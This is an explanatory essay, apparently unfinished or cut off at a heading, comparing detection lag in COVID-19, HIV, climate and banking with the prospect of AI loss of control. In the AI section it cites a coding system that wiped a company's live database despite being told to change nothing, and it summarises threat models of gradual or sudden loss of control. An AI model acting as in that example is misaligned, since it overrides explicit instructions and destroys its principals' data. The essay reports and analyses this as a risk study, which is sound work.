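# Detection lag in pandemics, climate and banking, and what it implies for AI loss of control

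## What detection lag and commitment mean

Detection lag is the time between a change happening and someone recognising it. It occurs in medicine, climate science, banking and most other fields where people manage something they cannot observe directly. A person with a new virus can feel well for days while passing it on. Refrigerant gas damages the ozone layer only after drifting up through the lower atmosphere. A bank can owe more than it owns while its branches operate as usual. Case counts, ozone readings and a bank's accounts therefore show an earlier state of the world or an inaccurate one.

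Commitment is a climate science term for the future change that will follow from what has already happened, under a stated assumption about what people do next. A disaster can involve commitment without detection lag, or the reverse, because detection lag depends on what people know and commitment depends on causes already at work.

People who worry about losing control of artificial intelligence (AI) often draw analogies with other disasters, especially COVID-19 in early 2020. They fear that by the time the problem is obvious, it will be too late to do much about it. How far the analogy holds depends on the kind of delay involved.

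### Four dates

Suppose a pipe leaks under a house. From January, a damp meter would detect the water. In March the foundations become too weak for an ordinary repair to save them. In June the owner notices a crack and works out the cause, and in September the builders arrive. These four dates mark, in order, when somebody could have detected the problem, when the outcome was settled, when somebody recognised the problem and when somebody acted.

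The leak was detectable in January, two months before the foundations were lost in March, so an owner who had a meter and checked it regularly would have kept the house. If the foundations had been lost in December, a meter would not have helped, and the only defence would have been to replace old pipes before they leaked. Better monitoring is worth buying when a problem can be detected before the damage becomes unavoidable. Otherwise people have to act on a forecast, which is harder to justify to whoever is paying.

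Economists have long divided delay in a similar way. Milton Friedman, quoted in the Brookings Institution paper *Fiscal Monetary Activism: Some Analytical Issues*, listed three lags in government attempts to steer the economy: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. He didn't include a date for when the need became detectable, but he did include the wait after people act, which can also do harm. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) found that in the first European wave, the effect of distancing measures typically took at least nine days to show in the data.

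### The lag formula

The formula for the present size of a hidden, growing thing uses three quantities. The doubling time, T, is how long the thing takes to double at its current growth rate. The lag, L, is how old the information is. The ascertainment rate, a, is the share of true cases that the measuring system records.

Today's record describes the world of L days ago, and it caught only a share a of what was there, so the true level back then was the recorded level divided by a. Since then L days have passed, which is L/T doublings, and each doubling multiplies the level by two. Hence:

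**true present level = recorded level × 2^(L/T) ÷ a**

Suppose infections double every three days, and a system catches one in ten of them, nine days late. If it has recorded 1,000 infections, there were 10,000 nine days ago. They have since doubled three times, to 80,000. The true number is 80 times the recorded one, even though nobody has made a mistake or hidden anything.

The one-in-ten figure is only for illustration, but the other two are realistic. Pellis and colleagues estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before countries brought in strong measures, and that the delay from infection to detection was nine days or more almost everywhere. Three doublings in nine days make an eightfold rise before a newly infected person appears in the figures.

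L and T are in the exponent and a is not, so errors in L and T can change the estimate much more. If the system catches one infection in twenty instead of one in ten, the estimate rises from 80,000 to 160,000. If the doubling time is a day and a half instead of three days, it rises from 80,000 to 640,000. Much of the early published literature on COVID-19 put the doubling time at five to seven days. Using six days in the formula would have given about 28,000.

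Poor recording does less harm to the estimate of growth. A system that always catches a tenth of cases will show 100, then 200, then 400, which gives the right doubling time even though each count is far too low. But if laboratories fall behind and the share drops, growth looks slower than it is, and a burst of extra testing makes it look faster for a while. The formula also assumes that the growth rate stayed the same throughout the lag, so it overstates the present level if people had already begun to change their behaviour in ways that slowed growth.

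News coverage of epidemics tends to focus on the reproduction number (R), the average number of new cases that one case causes. Cases grow while R is above 1, but R alone doesn't determine how fast. Pellis and colleagues point out that an R of 2.2 can mean a doubling time of 7.4 days or about 3.5 days, depending on how quickly each infected person infects the next. Over a nine-day detection lag, cases would multiply by 2.3 with the longer doubling time and by about six with the shorter one.

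Shortening the lag therefore helps, at least in models. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates an outbreak that starts with 100 exposed people, in which a government tightens or loosens restrictions according to the latest counts. Replacing 14-day-old hospital counts with two-day-old rapid-test counts cut total cases by 80% and the average level of restrictions by 6.7%. Part of the gain comes from the government responding more strongly when its counts are newer. The simulation builds this in because a government working from old figures has to respond more gently, and no change to the policy rule removes the limit that the delay imposes.

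### Unseen growth, commitment and unrecognised loss

The formula fits epidemics. It does not fit everything that people describe as lagging, because the word covers at least three different structures.

In an epidemic, the hidden part is the new infections that have occurred since the information was current, and it grows exponentially. Without exponential growth, old information would be only slightly wrong.

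Commitment works through a stock, an accumulated quantity that goes on having effects. Suppose a factory releases ten tonnes of a harmful gas every year, and the gas takes five years to reach the place where it does damage. When the first damage appears, 50 tonnes are already on the way, and they will keep arriving for five years after the factory shuts. This hidden amount is the yearly release times the delay, and it builds up without any exponential growth. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, behave roughly like this because the lower atmosphere does not destroy them, and they drift upwards until they reach the ozone layer.

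How much climate change is committed depends on what one assumes people will do next, so climate scientists define a separate commitment for each assumption. *AR6 WGI Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, lists several. The constant composition commitment is the climate change still to come if the composition of the atmosphere stayed fixed. The constant emissions commitment is the change that would follow if emissions continued at a constant rate. The zero-emissions commitment (ZEC) is the further warming or cooling after emissions stop, and researchers often calculate it for carbon dioxide alone. These are different quantities, so a claim that some amount of warming is "locked in" is unclear unless the speaker specifies which one it refers to.

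In an insolvent bank, by contrast, the loss has already happened, but nobody has acknowledged it. A bank is insolvent when its assets, at their true value, are worth less than its debts. Say a bank has lent out $100 million and owes its depositors $95 million. Some borrowers default, and the loans are now worth $90 million. The bank is $5 million short, but its books still show $100 million because nobody has marked the loans down. The loss need not grow, and no further loss is already on its way. Delay can still make matters worse through what managers and depositors do in the meantime, but that is a separate mechanism that needs its own evidence.

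The three cases differ in what would happen if the cause stopped tonight. If nobody caught the virus after midnight, recorded cases would keep rising for a week or two as older infections were detected, and then fall. If the factory closed, the damage would continue for five years. If the bank stopped lending, it would still be $5 million short. Only the epidemic example relies on exponential growth to explain why the records are misleading. Anyone who applies epidemic arithmetic to AI therefore has to show that something in AI is spreading or multiplying in that way, and a bank failure is not evidence of that.

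### "Settled" depends on what people can still do

If the owner of the leaking house could call only an ordinary builder, the foundations were beyond saving in March. A specialist firm that could prop up the building might still have saved them in May. With the same leak, the date when the foundations are beyond saving could therefore be two months later, depending on who is available to repair them.

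*The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster et al., 2018) calculates the latest year in which the world could start cutting emissions and still have a 67% chance of keeping warming below 2°C in 2100. That year is 2035 if the share of renewable energy rises by 2% a year, and 2045 if it rises by 5% a year. In the 2% case, removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air late in the century moves the date to 2042, while cutting the acceptable risk of failure from 33% to 5% moves it to 2022. Uncertainty in the model itself shifts the date by a few years at most. Most of the 23-year spread between these dates comes from what people are able and willing to do, and from how much risk they accept.

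Crossing a threshold does not always make the consequences unavoidable. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system moves to a different state by its own dynamics. *Target atmospheric CO2* (Hansen et al., 2008) separates two ideas that are often called tipping points. The "tipping level" is the amount of climate forcing (the change that greenhouse gases and other influences cause in the planet's energy balance) that would bring about some consequence if it lasted long enough. The "point of no return" is the state beyond which the consequence follows even if the forcing comes down again. Oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, which hides the damage but also leaves time to undo it. The world can therefore exceed a tipping level for a time and still recover, provided the forcing falls before irreversible change begins. An epidemic leaves less room for delay, since each day adds new infections.

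### AI loss of control and the point of no return

AI loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. Published definitions differ mostly on how hard regaining control must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only scenarios in which it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases where people passively hand over control as well as those where AI systems actively undermine it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader, and counts any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

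Which events count as loss of control depends on the wording of the definition. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding system that wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This counts under the European wording but not under the narrower ones, because people easily took back control. The paper proposes a scale instead: "deviation" for events that are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control for those that are difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control for those that are permanent and as severe as possible.

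The narrow definitions complicate detection, because people may not know whether control is recoverable until they have tried to recover it. On the first day, an event at the bottom of the scale could look much the same as one at the top.

Loss of control may have no first day. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes an account in which control is lost gradually through drift and growing dependence on AI, without any single event. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the theory of control. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so it is a matter of degree and depends on whose goals are in question. They list lagging indicators, measures that change only after the thing they track has changed, as one way control can fail.

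In *The date of AI Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters for planning is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it much. That could come years before any AI holds political power. Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a developer has a superhuman system safely contained, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals, and rivals will soon build and release their own. In the second, weaker AI systems are already earning so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI-driven persuasion has made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

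Kokotajlo's post quotes Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, from the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Ord was explaining an estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of losing its long-term potential this century, and said the date to watch is "the time when you can do something about it". For an asteroid, that is the last day to launch a deflection mission or to start storing enough food. Ord dates the catastrophe to that day rather than to the impact. Elsewhere in the interview, Ord notes that no known deflection method would work on an asteroid big enough to threaten extinction, so for an asteroid of that size only the deadline for storing food matters.

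A reader of Kokotajlo's post made the general objection that a point of no return is part of a planner's model, not a fact about the world. The reader gave the example of a falling ball and a net. A net that can absorb 49 units of momentum can stop a one-kilogram ball during the first five seconds of its fall, and a net twice as strong can stop it during the first ten. The ball therefore has no point of no return unless a net is specified. The reader added that influence over something as complicated as AI is probably lost gradually over decades, so no single date would stand out even in hindsight.

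Kokotajlo largely agreed, replying that the post had always defined the date relative to a particular group and that group's current influence. He had also acknowledged in the post that the loss might be gradual and might already have begun. The objection is correct, and the climate figures support it, but it does not make the idea useless. Aengenheyster and colleagues got usable dates by specifying the target, the means and the acceptable risk, and then running a model. Kokotajlo's examples specify none of these precisely and include no model. They show that a point of no return could arrive early, but they provide no way to estimate when.

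Seven earlier disasters are relevant to AI loss of control: COVID-19, HIV, global warming, the ozone hole, the insolvent banks of the United States and Japan, the 2008 financial crisis and Silicon Valley Bank. For each, we can ask what was hidden, how long it stayed hidden, and what people could still have done when they found out. For AI, the question is whether a loss of control would resemble unseen growth, a commitment already made or a loss nobody has yet recognised, and whether people would find out while they could still reverse it.

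## COVID-19 in early 2020

In early 2020, governments in Europe and the United States judged the spread of COVID-19 mainly by counting confirmed cases. An infection appeared in that count only after several successive delays.

### From infection to the record

The first delay is the incubation period, the time from infection to symptoms. Its median is 5.2 days, and 95% of people fall between two and 11 days, according to research reviewed in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021). The second delay is the wait between first symptoms and hospital. This mattered in Britain because from 13 March officials told people with symptoms to stay at home, and tested them only if they needed hospital care. Pellis and colleagues put the average wait at 5.1 days in the UK, 4.4 in Hong Kong and 2.6 in Singapore.

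A laboratory then had to run the test, and somebody had to enter the result. Confirmed cases at first took up to three weeks to reach the British health database, according to Briefly's *UK Covid-19 pandemic surveillance was weeks out of date*, a news summary of a later public inquiry. The nine-day delay that Pellis and colleagues report is a minimum, because it covers only incubation and the wait for hospital.

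Death counts lagged further behind infections than case counts did. The studies in Wood's review give averages of 18 to 20 days from symptoms to death, which puts death more than three weeks after infection. In *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave*, Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues (2021) allowed another two to 22 days for a death to reach the official figures. Deaths are harder to miss than infections, so death counts were more complete than case counts, but they reflected an earlier stage of the epidemic.

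### Why growth and delay matter more than R for timing

To measure how fast the virus spread before governments intervened, Pellis and colleagues studied every European country with more than 1,000 confirmed cases by 27 March. They fitted an exponential curve to each country's confirmed cases over the nine days after the total reached 20. The doubling time averaged three days and ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 days across countries.

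Extra testing can inflate case counts, but it could not easily explain the rise in Italian hospital and intensive care admissions, which doubled every two to three days.

Britain asked people with symptoms to isolate from 13 March, but daily confirmed cases kept growing at the same rate for about nine days, rising roughly eightfold. Cases in Italy followed a similar path after it closed its schools on 5 March. Neither example shows the effect of a single measure, because both governments added stronger ones within days. Adding up the separate delays gives better evidence for the nine-day lag.

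A government learns that a mild measure is too weak only after more than a week of growth in infections, and it then has to wait again to judge a stronger one. Doubling the number of hospital beds delays a shortage by only three days.

Pellis and colleagues argue that the growth rate and the delay are more useful than the reproduction number, R, for deciding when to act. R determines how much transmission has to fall (by half if R is 2, by three-quarters if R is 4), but not how soon. It is also a poor guide to how difficult that reduction will be to achieve. If R is 4 but people pass on the virus only after they have symptoms, isolating the sick could be enough. If R is 2 and most transmission happens before symptoms, a government may have to quarantine people who feel well.

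R is also hard to estimate. Pellis and colleagues found that a growth rate of 0.25 a day was compatible with an R from 2 to 5, depending mainly on how much people transmit before symptoms. Dropkin (2020), in *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0*, started from almost the same growth rate, 0.254, and got 6.94. Anyone with daily counts can estimate the growth rate without knowing how much transmission occurs before symptoms. A government still needs some idea of R to decide how strict its measures must be, but it can tell from the growth rate alone that the matter is urgent.

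### How the spread went unseen

Davis and colleagues reconstructed how COVID-19 spread in the months before countries tested widely. Their model divides the world into more than 3,200 areas around transport hubs and links them with real data on flights and commuting. Each run starts with 20 infections in Wuhan in late November 2019 and simulates transmission and travel as chance events. From a large number of runs, the researchers kept those that matched the infected travellers from China whom other countries had found by 21 January. Epidemiologists were already using such exported cases to estimate the size of Wuhan's outbreak. The runs also had to show Italy as the first European country with sustained spread, as other evidence indicated.

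Local transmission counts as established here once a place has at least ten new infections a day, because an outbreak of that size is very unlikely to die out by chance. California probably reached that level by the week of 19 January and New York by the week of 2 February. Italy, the UK, Germany and France reached it around the end of January. These dates are model estimates and could be wrong by weeks. The 90% range for Italy covers most of January.

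By 8 March, the United States had detected an estimated nine in every 1,000 infections and Europe 35 in every 1,000. The 90% ranges are wide, from one to 35 per 1,000 for the United States and from four to 90 per 1,000 for Europe.

Those shares reflect both delays in detection and cases that were never detected, which the lag formula separates. If infections doubled every three days and took nine days to detect, only one infection in eight was old enough to have been detected. Europe's 35 in 1,000 would then mean that its tests eventually caught about 28% of infections, and the American figure would mean about 7%. On these assumptions, delay did more than missed cases to hide the epidemic in Europe, but less in the United States. Given the ranges, either percentage could be several times too high or too low.

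Many cases were missed because most countries reserved tests for people with both symptoms and a travel history linked to China. Between 21 January and 23 February, American doctors diagnosed 14 cases, not counting people the government had brought home from abroad. Twelve of the 14 had travelled from China and the other two lived with someone infected, according to *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19* (Schuchat, 2020), an account from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The testing rule could hardly have found anyone else, so the outbreak looked confined to travellers. In February, 139,000 people flew to the United States from Italy, where the virus was already spreading. Sewage testing would have avoided this problem, since it does not depend on who qualifies for a test.

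Tests were scarce as well, and some infected people never felt ill. Many of those who did were mistaken for influenza patients. Several American cities, including Seattle, tracked how many patients came in with respiratory illness, but none detected anything unusual because it was influenza season. In early March, Santa Clara County in California tested patients with respiratory symptoms at four urgent care centres. Influenza accounted for 23% of the illnesses. Of the patients without influenza, 11% had the new virus, or about 8% of the whole group. A clinic that only counted patients with respiratory symptoms could easily have missed an increase of that size.

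Low case counts made the American outbreak appear contained at the end of February, so the authorities did not recommend limits on gatherings. More than a million people attended Mardi Gras in Louisiana. In Albany, Georgia, more than 100 people went to a funeral, and the surrounding county later had one of the highest rates of COVID-19 in the country.

Recorded American cases then rose more than 1,000-fold in three weeks. Infections doubling every three days, the European rate, would grow only 128-fold in that time. If the American epidemic grew at that rate, much of the recorded surge was testing catching up with existing infections. The case count had understated the size of the outbreak at first, then overstated how fast it was growing. In simulations by Davis and colleagues, the epidemic developed considerably later when testing ignored travel history.

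### Working from a first death to the present

When tests are lacking, the first death can be used to estimate roughly how many people have been infected. England recorded its first COVID-19 death on 5 March 2020. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated that about 1% of infections in England were fatal at the start of the first wave. Suppose also that death comes 24 days after infection and infections double every three days.

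- **Back to the infection.** One death implies about 100 infections by the time that person caught the virus, around 10 February.
- **Forward to the day of death.** Twenty-four days is eight doublings, which multiplies the 100 infections by 256. By 5 March there would be about 25,600.

That estimate is probably too high, because 24 days is an average and some people die much sooner. When an epidemic is growing quickly, recent infections far outnumber old ones, so the first deaths are disproportionately among people who died soon after infection. One of the distributions in Wood's review has a mean of 17.8 days from symptoms to death and a standard deviation of 8.4 days. Using that spread instead of a fixed delay lowers the estimate to about 6,000.

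The estimate also depends on how fast infections were doubling. If they doubled every six days, the same method gives about 1,000. Chance has a large effect too, because with a 1% risk of death for each infection, the first death could follow a handful of infections or several hundred. And if doctors had missed earlier deaths, the estimate is too low. Two or three days after England's confirmed total passed 100, a cautious official could have said only that the country probably had thousands of infections.

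### Underestimating the speed

British officials were using the wrong doubling time until 20 March. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised the government, had estimated it at five to six days. That day Pellis and colleagues presented their three-day estimate to SAGE's modelling group, and a separate analysis from Public Health England supported it. SAGE quickly revised its figure, and the government closed pubs and restaurants the same day. On 23 March the researchers presented their estimate of a nine-day delay, which meant that hospitals would probably exceed their planned limits even if the government acted at once. The first national lockdown came into force the next day.

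SAGE's members understood exponential growth. Their original figure matched early studies of Wuhan, which leading journals had published and other researchers kept citing. Correcting the literature was slow. A journal took a month to reject the paper by Pellis and colleagues for not being novel enough, and later rejected a revised version partly because it was out of date.

People without a model can make the simpler mistake of assuming that cases grow in a straight line. If they see cases rise from 1,000 to 2,000 in three days, they will expect 5,000 nine days later, when repeated doubling gives 16,000. SAGE's error is not direct evidence that people think this way, but Pellis and colleagues report that countries commonly misjudged a small number of early cases. Italy had recorded 7,375 cases and 366 deaths when it locked down. India locked down two weeks later with 434 cases and no deaths,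 after it had the chance to see what happened in Europe.

### Would an earlier lockdown have saved 23,000 lives?

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by Baroness Hallett, published its findings on the political response, *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (Hallett, 2025), on 20 November 2025. In the accompanying statement, *Module 2 Report*, Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month". She said that the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary if the voluntary restrictions of 16 March had come earlier. She also said that if the lockdown of 23 March had come a week earlier, England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave, a reduction of 48%.

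The 48% comes from Knock and colleagues, who fitted a model of the epidemic in homes, hospitals and care homes to data on deaths, admissions, tests and antibodies. In the model, starting the lockdown a week earlier cut deaths up to 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400), so the reduction could be anything from about 10,000 to 33,000. They also warned that an earlier lockdown could lead to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions came earlier too. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* points out that the report does not suggest fewer people would have died over the whole pandemic.

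Britain's statistics regulator objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026) that the Inquiry's executive summary overstated the certainty of the 23,000 figure by saying that modelling had "established" it. Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College epidemiologist who gave the figure in evidence, also confirmed to the regulator that the model moved the voluntary restrictions a week earlier as well as the mandatory lockdown. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate for both sets of measures together, not for the lockdown alone. The Inquiry's secretary accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* (Connah) that "established" was too definitive but maintained that the finding rested on all the evidence.

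Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, also moved both sets of measures a week earlier and found a larger effect, with 34,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 June and a lockdown of 35 days instead of 69. They used a simpler method, estimating how fast confirmed cases grew before the measures, after the voluntary ones and after lockdown, then shifting the dates at which the growth rate changed. This assumes that people would have complied just as readily a week earlier, when fewer deaths had occurred to frighten them.

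Wood disputes that lockdown caused infections to start falling. Using the dates of deaths to estimate when people were infected, Wood found that fatal infections in the UK were already falling before the lockdown began. In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, they started to fall only a day or two later than in the UK. But Arnold and colleagues found that UK cases were still growing by about 6% a day under the voluntary measures and shrank only after lockdown. They relied on confirmed cases, which Wood considers too distorted by changes in testing. Wood's method depends on inferring a smooth curve of infections from deaths that occurred weeks later. Although the data are probably as complete as they will ever be, researchers still disagree about the week in which infections peaked.

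A wave can also peak and then decline slowly. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) questioned whether full lockdowns were necessary to reverse the waves in several European countries. *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of `Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'* (2025) replied that deaths in England fell by 28% a week during the lockdown of early 2021. Had they fallen by 10% a week from the same level, more than twice as many people would have died over 15 weeks.

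The economist David Paton, in UnHerd (2025), rejects the 23,000 figure. He cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and a study that found no benefit from locking down earlier. An average over many places and dates is weak evidence about the effect of interrupting one outbreak while it is doubling every three days. The second study is more relevant, but it conflicts with Davis and colleagues' finding that places in Europe and the United States that acted when they had fewer recorded cases had fewer infections by July. Both studies compare places that differ in many other ways.

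If Wood is right, the case for a mandatory lockdown is weaker, but the Inquiry's other claim is stronger. If voluntary measures could turn the wave in late March, they could probably have done so a week earlier, when it was a quarter or a fifth of the size. There is much better evidence that a week mattered than there is for any precise number of deaths.

### How much was already settled

The estimate of 6,000 infections implies that about 60 of the people already infected in England on the day of the first death would die. The cruder calculation gives about 250. Both figures are around half a percent or less of the 48,600 deaths in the first wave. Even these deaths were not all inevitable. Knock and colleagues estimated that the share of infections that proved fatal fell from 1.00% to 0.79% over the wave, probably because hospitals got better at treating patients and came under less strain.

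The rest depended on later infections, and so on what people did next. Models of England and China both give very different death tolls for different starting dates:

| Study and place | Deaths if measures came a week earlier | Deaths with the actual dates | Deaths if measures came a week later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Knock and colleagues, England to 1 July | 25,600 | 48,600 | 132,800 |
| Arnold and colleagues, England to 1 June | 12,000 | 46,400 | not estimated |
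| Zhang and colleagues, mainland China to 21 April | 1,800 | 4,300 | 9,900 |

China provides the strongest evidence that undetected spread had not settled the outcome. Zhang, Vynnycky and colleagues (2021), in *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China*, estimated that the authorities detected only 3.5% of infections before 19 January, the same share that Davis and colleagues give for Europe in early March. Wuhan locked down on 23 January, and controls soon covered the country. From about 8 February, R fell from 2.33 to 0.04. These estimates depend on official Chinese figures, to which the government added 1,290 deaths in April, but a revision of that size does not change the overall conclusion.

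People with undetected infections caused about 98% of the early spread in China, so isolating confirmed cases could not have stopped it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the main measure that worked was a drastic cut in contact among the general population. This let the authorities stop hidden infections from spreading without finding them, but a very large number of people, most of them uninfected, had to stay at home.

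Britain lost its milder options by delaying. Hallett concluded that by mid-March the UK's four governments had no choice but to impose a lockdown, and that their own earlier failures had put them in that position.

Better information was not enough to solve the problem. By autumn 2020 Britain had far more testing and a large random survey of infections, though the survey also lagged behind infections. On 11 December, as a more transmissible variant was spreading from Kent, it reported that infections had fallen in England overall and risen only modestly in London. But the second wave had been building since September, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* finds that the governments in London, Cardiff and Belfast again acted too late or too weakly. Scotland quickly brought in strict local measures and avoided a national lockdown that autumn.

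## HIV before AIDS was identified in 1981

HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, spread unseen for at least 50 years, compared with weeks for COVID-19. HIV gradually destroys the immune system, and AIDS (acquired immunodeficiency syndrome) is the late stage of infection, when patients develop infections and cancers that healthy people rarely get. American doctors first reported AIDS in 1981. Laboratories isolated the virus in 1983, and a blood test followed.

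### From Kinshasa to San Francisco

Nobody was counting HIV infections before 1981, so researchers have worked out the early history from the virus's genes. Faria and colleagues (2014), in *The early spread and epidemic ignition of HIV-1 in human populations*, traced the pandemic strain to Kinshasa, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, in about 1920 (95% range 1909 to 1930). For the next 40 years infections doubled roughly every seven years, only a little faster than the city's population. Around 1960 the doubling time fell to about two and a half years. Faria and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: clinics gave injections with unsterilised equipment in the 1950s, and sex workers began to see more clients in the early 1960s. A related strain, group O, grew at a similar pace until 1960 but never sped up, and it stayed mostly around Cameroon.

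*The emergence of HIV/AIDS in the Americas and beyond* (Gilbert, Rambaut and colleagues, 2007) estimates that the pandemic strain reached Haiti in about 1966 (1962 to 1970) and the United States in about 1969 (1966 to 1972), some 12 years before AIDS was identified. Haitian professionals who had worked in the newly independent Congo may have carried it to Haiti. *1970s and ‘Patient 0’ HIV-1 genomes illuminate early HIV/AIDS history* (Worobey, Watts and colleagues, 2016) puts the American arrival slightly later, in 1970 or 1971 (1969 to 1973). It also finds that the virus spread first in New York and reached San Francisco in about 1976. American infections were doubling about every ten months.

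### How genes and old blood give dates

HIV picks up copying errors at a fairly steady rate, changing about 0.25% of its genetic letters a year. When one lineage splits into two, both keep changing, so the difference between them grows by about 0.5 percentage points a year. If two viruses from 1979 differed at 3.5% of their letters, their last common ancestor would have existed around 1972, seven years earlier.

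Researchers estimate the rate of change from samples collected in known years. A virus frozen in 1979 had less time to change than one collected in 2005, and the difference in how much each has changed shows how fast changes build up. Software then searches a vast number of possible family trees, each with its own dates and rates, and keeps thousands that fit the sequences. The 95% range covers the dates in 95% of those trees. It spans several years because mutations happen by chance and some lineages change faster than others.

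The growth rates come from the shape of the phylogenetic tree and are less certain than the dates. Lineages branch in quick succession when an epidemic is growing fast, but the pattern also depends on how evenly people pass the virus on. Faria and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent acceleration around 1960 could reflect the virus moving from a small group with very many contacts into the general population.

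Faria and colleagues tested their dating method on a 1959 blood sample from Kinshasa. They treated its date as unknown, and the method estimated 1958, with a range of 1946 to 1970. *Direct evidence of extensive diversity of HIV-1 in Kinshasa by 1960* (2008) described a second virus, from a 1960 lymph node biopsy. The two viruses share only 88% of their genetic letters, as *Next-Generation Sequencing Reveals Continued Circulation of Rare HIV-1 Subtypes* notes, so HIV must have been spreading in people long before either patient caught it.

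Gryseels, Watts and colleagues (*A near full-length HIV-1 genome from 1966*, 2020) screened 1,645 central African tissue specimens from 1958 to 1966 and recovered a nearly complete genome from one of them. They date the origin of the pandemic lineage to between 1881 and 1918, which is earlier than the Faria estimate and overlaps it by only nine years. The virus could therefore have gone undetected for anywhere from about 50 to 100 years before 1981.

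### The objection to the Haitian account

In 2008, Pape and colleagues rejected the claim that HIV reached the United States from Haiti, objecting that it relied on old samples from five Haitian immigrants. They also argued that Haiti's early AIDS cases, which were mostly among men in cities, suggested that sex tourists had brought the virus into the country.

Worobey, Pitchenik and colleagues (2008), in *Reply to Pape et al*, answered that the analysis had also used 117 other sequences from 19 countries. They argued more generally that AIDS cases can't show where HIV arrived first, because cases appear years after infection, and soonest in whichever group the virus spreads through fastest. Stored Haitian blood from 1977 to 1979 could not show this either, because so few samples existed that testing them would probably have missed the virus even if 1,000 Haitians had it.

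The genomes that Worobey's team published in 2016 strengthened the Haitian account. The American viruses, including eight from 1978 and 1979, all fell on a single branch within an older and more varied group of Caribbean viruses. The analysis gave a Caribbean ancestor a probability above 99%, but such figures depend on which viruses researchers collected. *Multiple introductions and onward transmission of non-pandemic HIV-1 subtype B strains* describes an analysis that gave the United States a probability above 90% as the source, which the researchers blamed on having too many American samples. Worobey's team avoided this problem by using similar numbers of Caribbean and American genomes.

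*Conflicting Views in Narratives on HIV Transmission via Medical Care* considers spread from Haiti to the United States probable, but notes that a North American or European could have taken the virus home first and then to Haiti. If the lineage in the traveller's home country then died out, surviving viruses would show no trace of it. This possibility has little effect on the detection lag, because the lineage now in the United States still arrived about a decade before 1981.

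### The San Francisco City Clinic cohort

Between 1978 and 1980, about 6,875 gay and bisexual men who had attended the San Francisco City Clinic for sexually transmitted diseases enrolled in studies of hepatitis B. Six of the first ten San Franciscans reported with AIDS in 1981 were among them. The researchers had kept blood from the studies, so once an HIV test existed, they could see who had already been infected in 1978.

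CDC's *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome in the San Francisco Cohort Study, 1978-1985* gives the share with antibodies in a representative sample, along with the AIDS cases in the whole cohort. Applying the sample's percentages to all 6,875 men gives a rough number of infections:

| Date | Sample with HIV antibodies | Infections implied in the cohort | AIDS cases reported so far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
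| 1978 | 4.5% | 310 | AIDS not yet recognised |
| 1984 | 67.3% | 4,630 | 166 |
| August 1985 | 73.1% | 5,030 | 262 |

In 1984, two-thirds of the men had the virus, but only 2.4% had been diagnosed with AIDS. There were about 28 infections for every AIDS case, so counting diagnoses would have greatly understated how far the virus had spread.

The case count also made the epidemic seem to be growing fast when most of the infections had already happened. Between 1984 and August 1985, AIDS cases rose by 58%, while infections rose by only about 9%. Hessol, Lifson and colleagues (1989), in *Prevalence, incidence, and progression of human immunodeficiency virus infection*, tested stored blood from 320 men in the clinic's hepatitis vaccine trials and found that new infections had peaked between 1980 and 1982.

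These men were at much higher risk than most people, and CDC knew of no population with a higher rate of AIDS. But HIV spread similarly in New York. Stevens, Taylor and colleagues (1986), in *Human T-Cell Lymphotropic Virus Type III infection in a Cohort*, studied 378 gay men there who had also taken part in hepatitis B research. HIV antibodies were present in 6.6% of them in 1978 or 1979 and in 43.7% by early 1984.

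Worobey's team later used frozen blood from both cities for its 2016 study. The genetic material had broken into short pieces, and only eight of the 53 samples the team tried gave a complete genome. Including these early genomes raised the estimated probability that the American epidemic began in New York to 99%, from 67% with only later American samples.

Hospital collections are less useful for measuring how common a disease was because, as *Historic and Prehistoric Epidemics* points out, they tend to contain only the most interesting specimens. The hepatitis studies had taken blood from thousands of men whether or not they seemed ill, so the frozen samples showed how many of them had HIV as well as what the virus looked like.

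### Why doctors did not notice it

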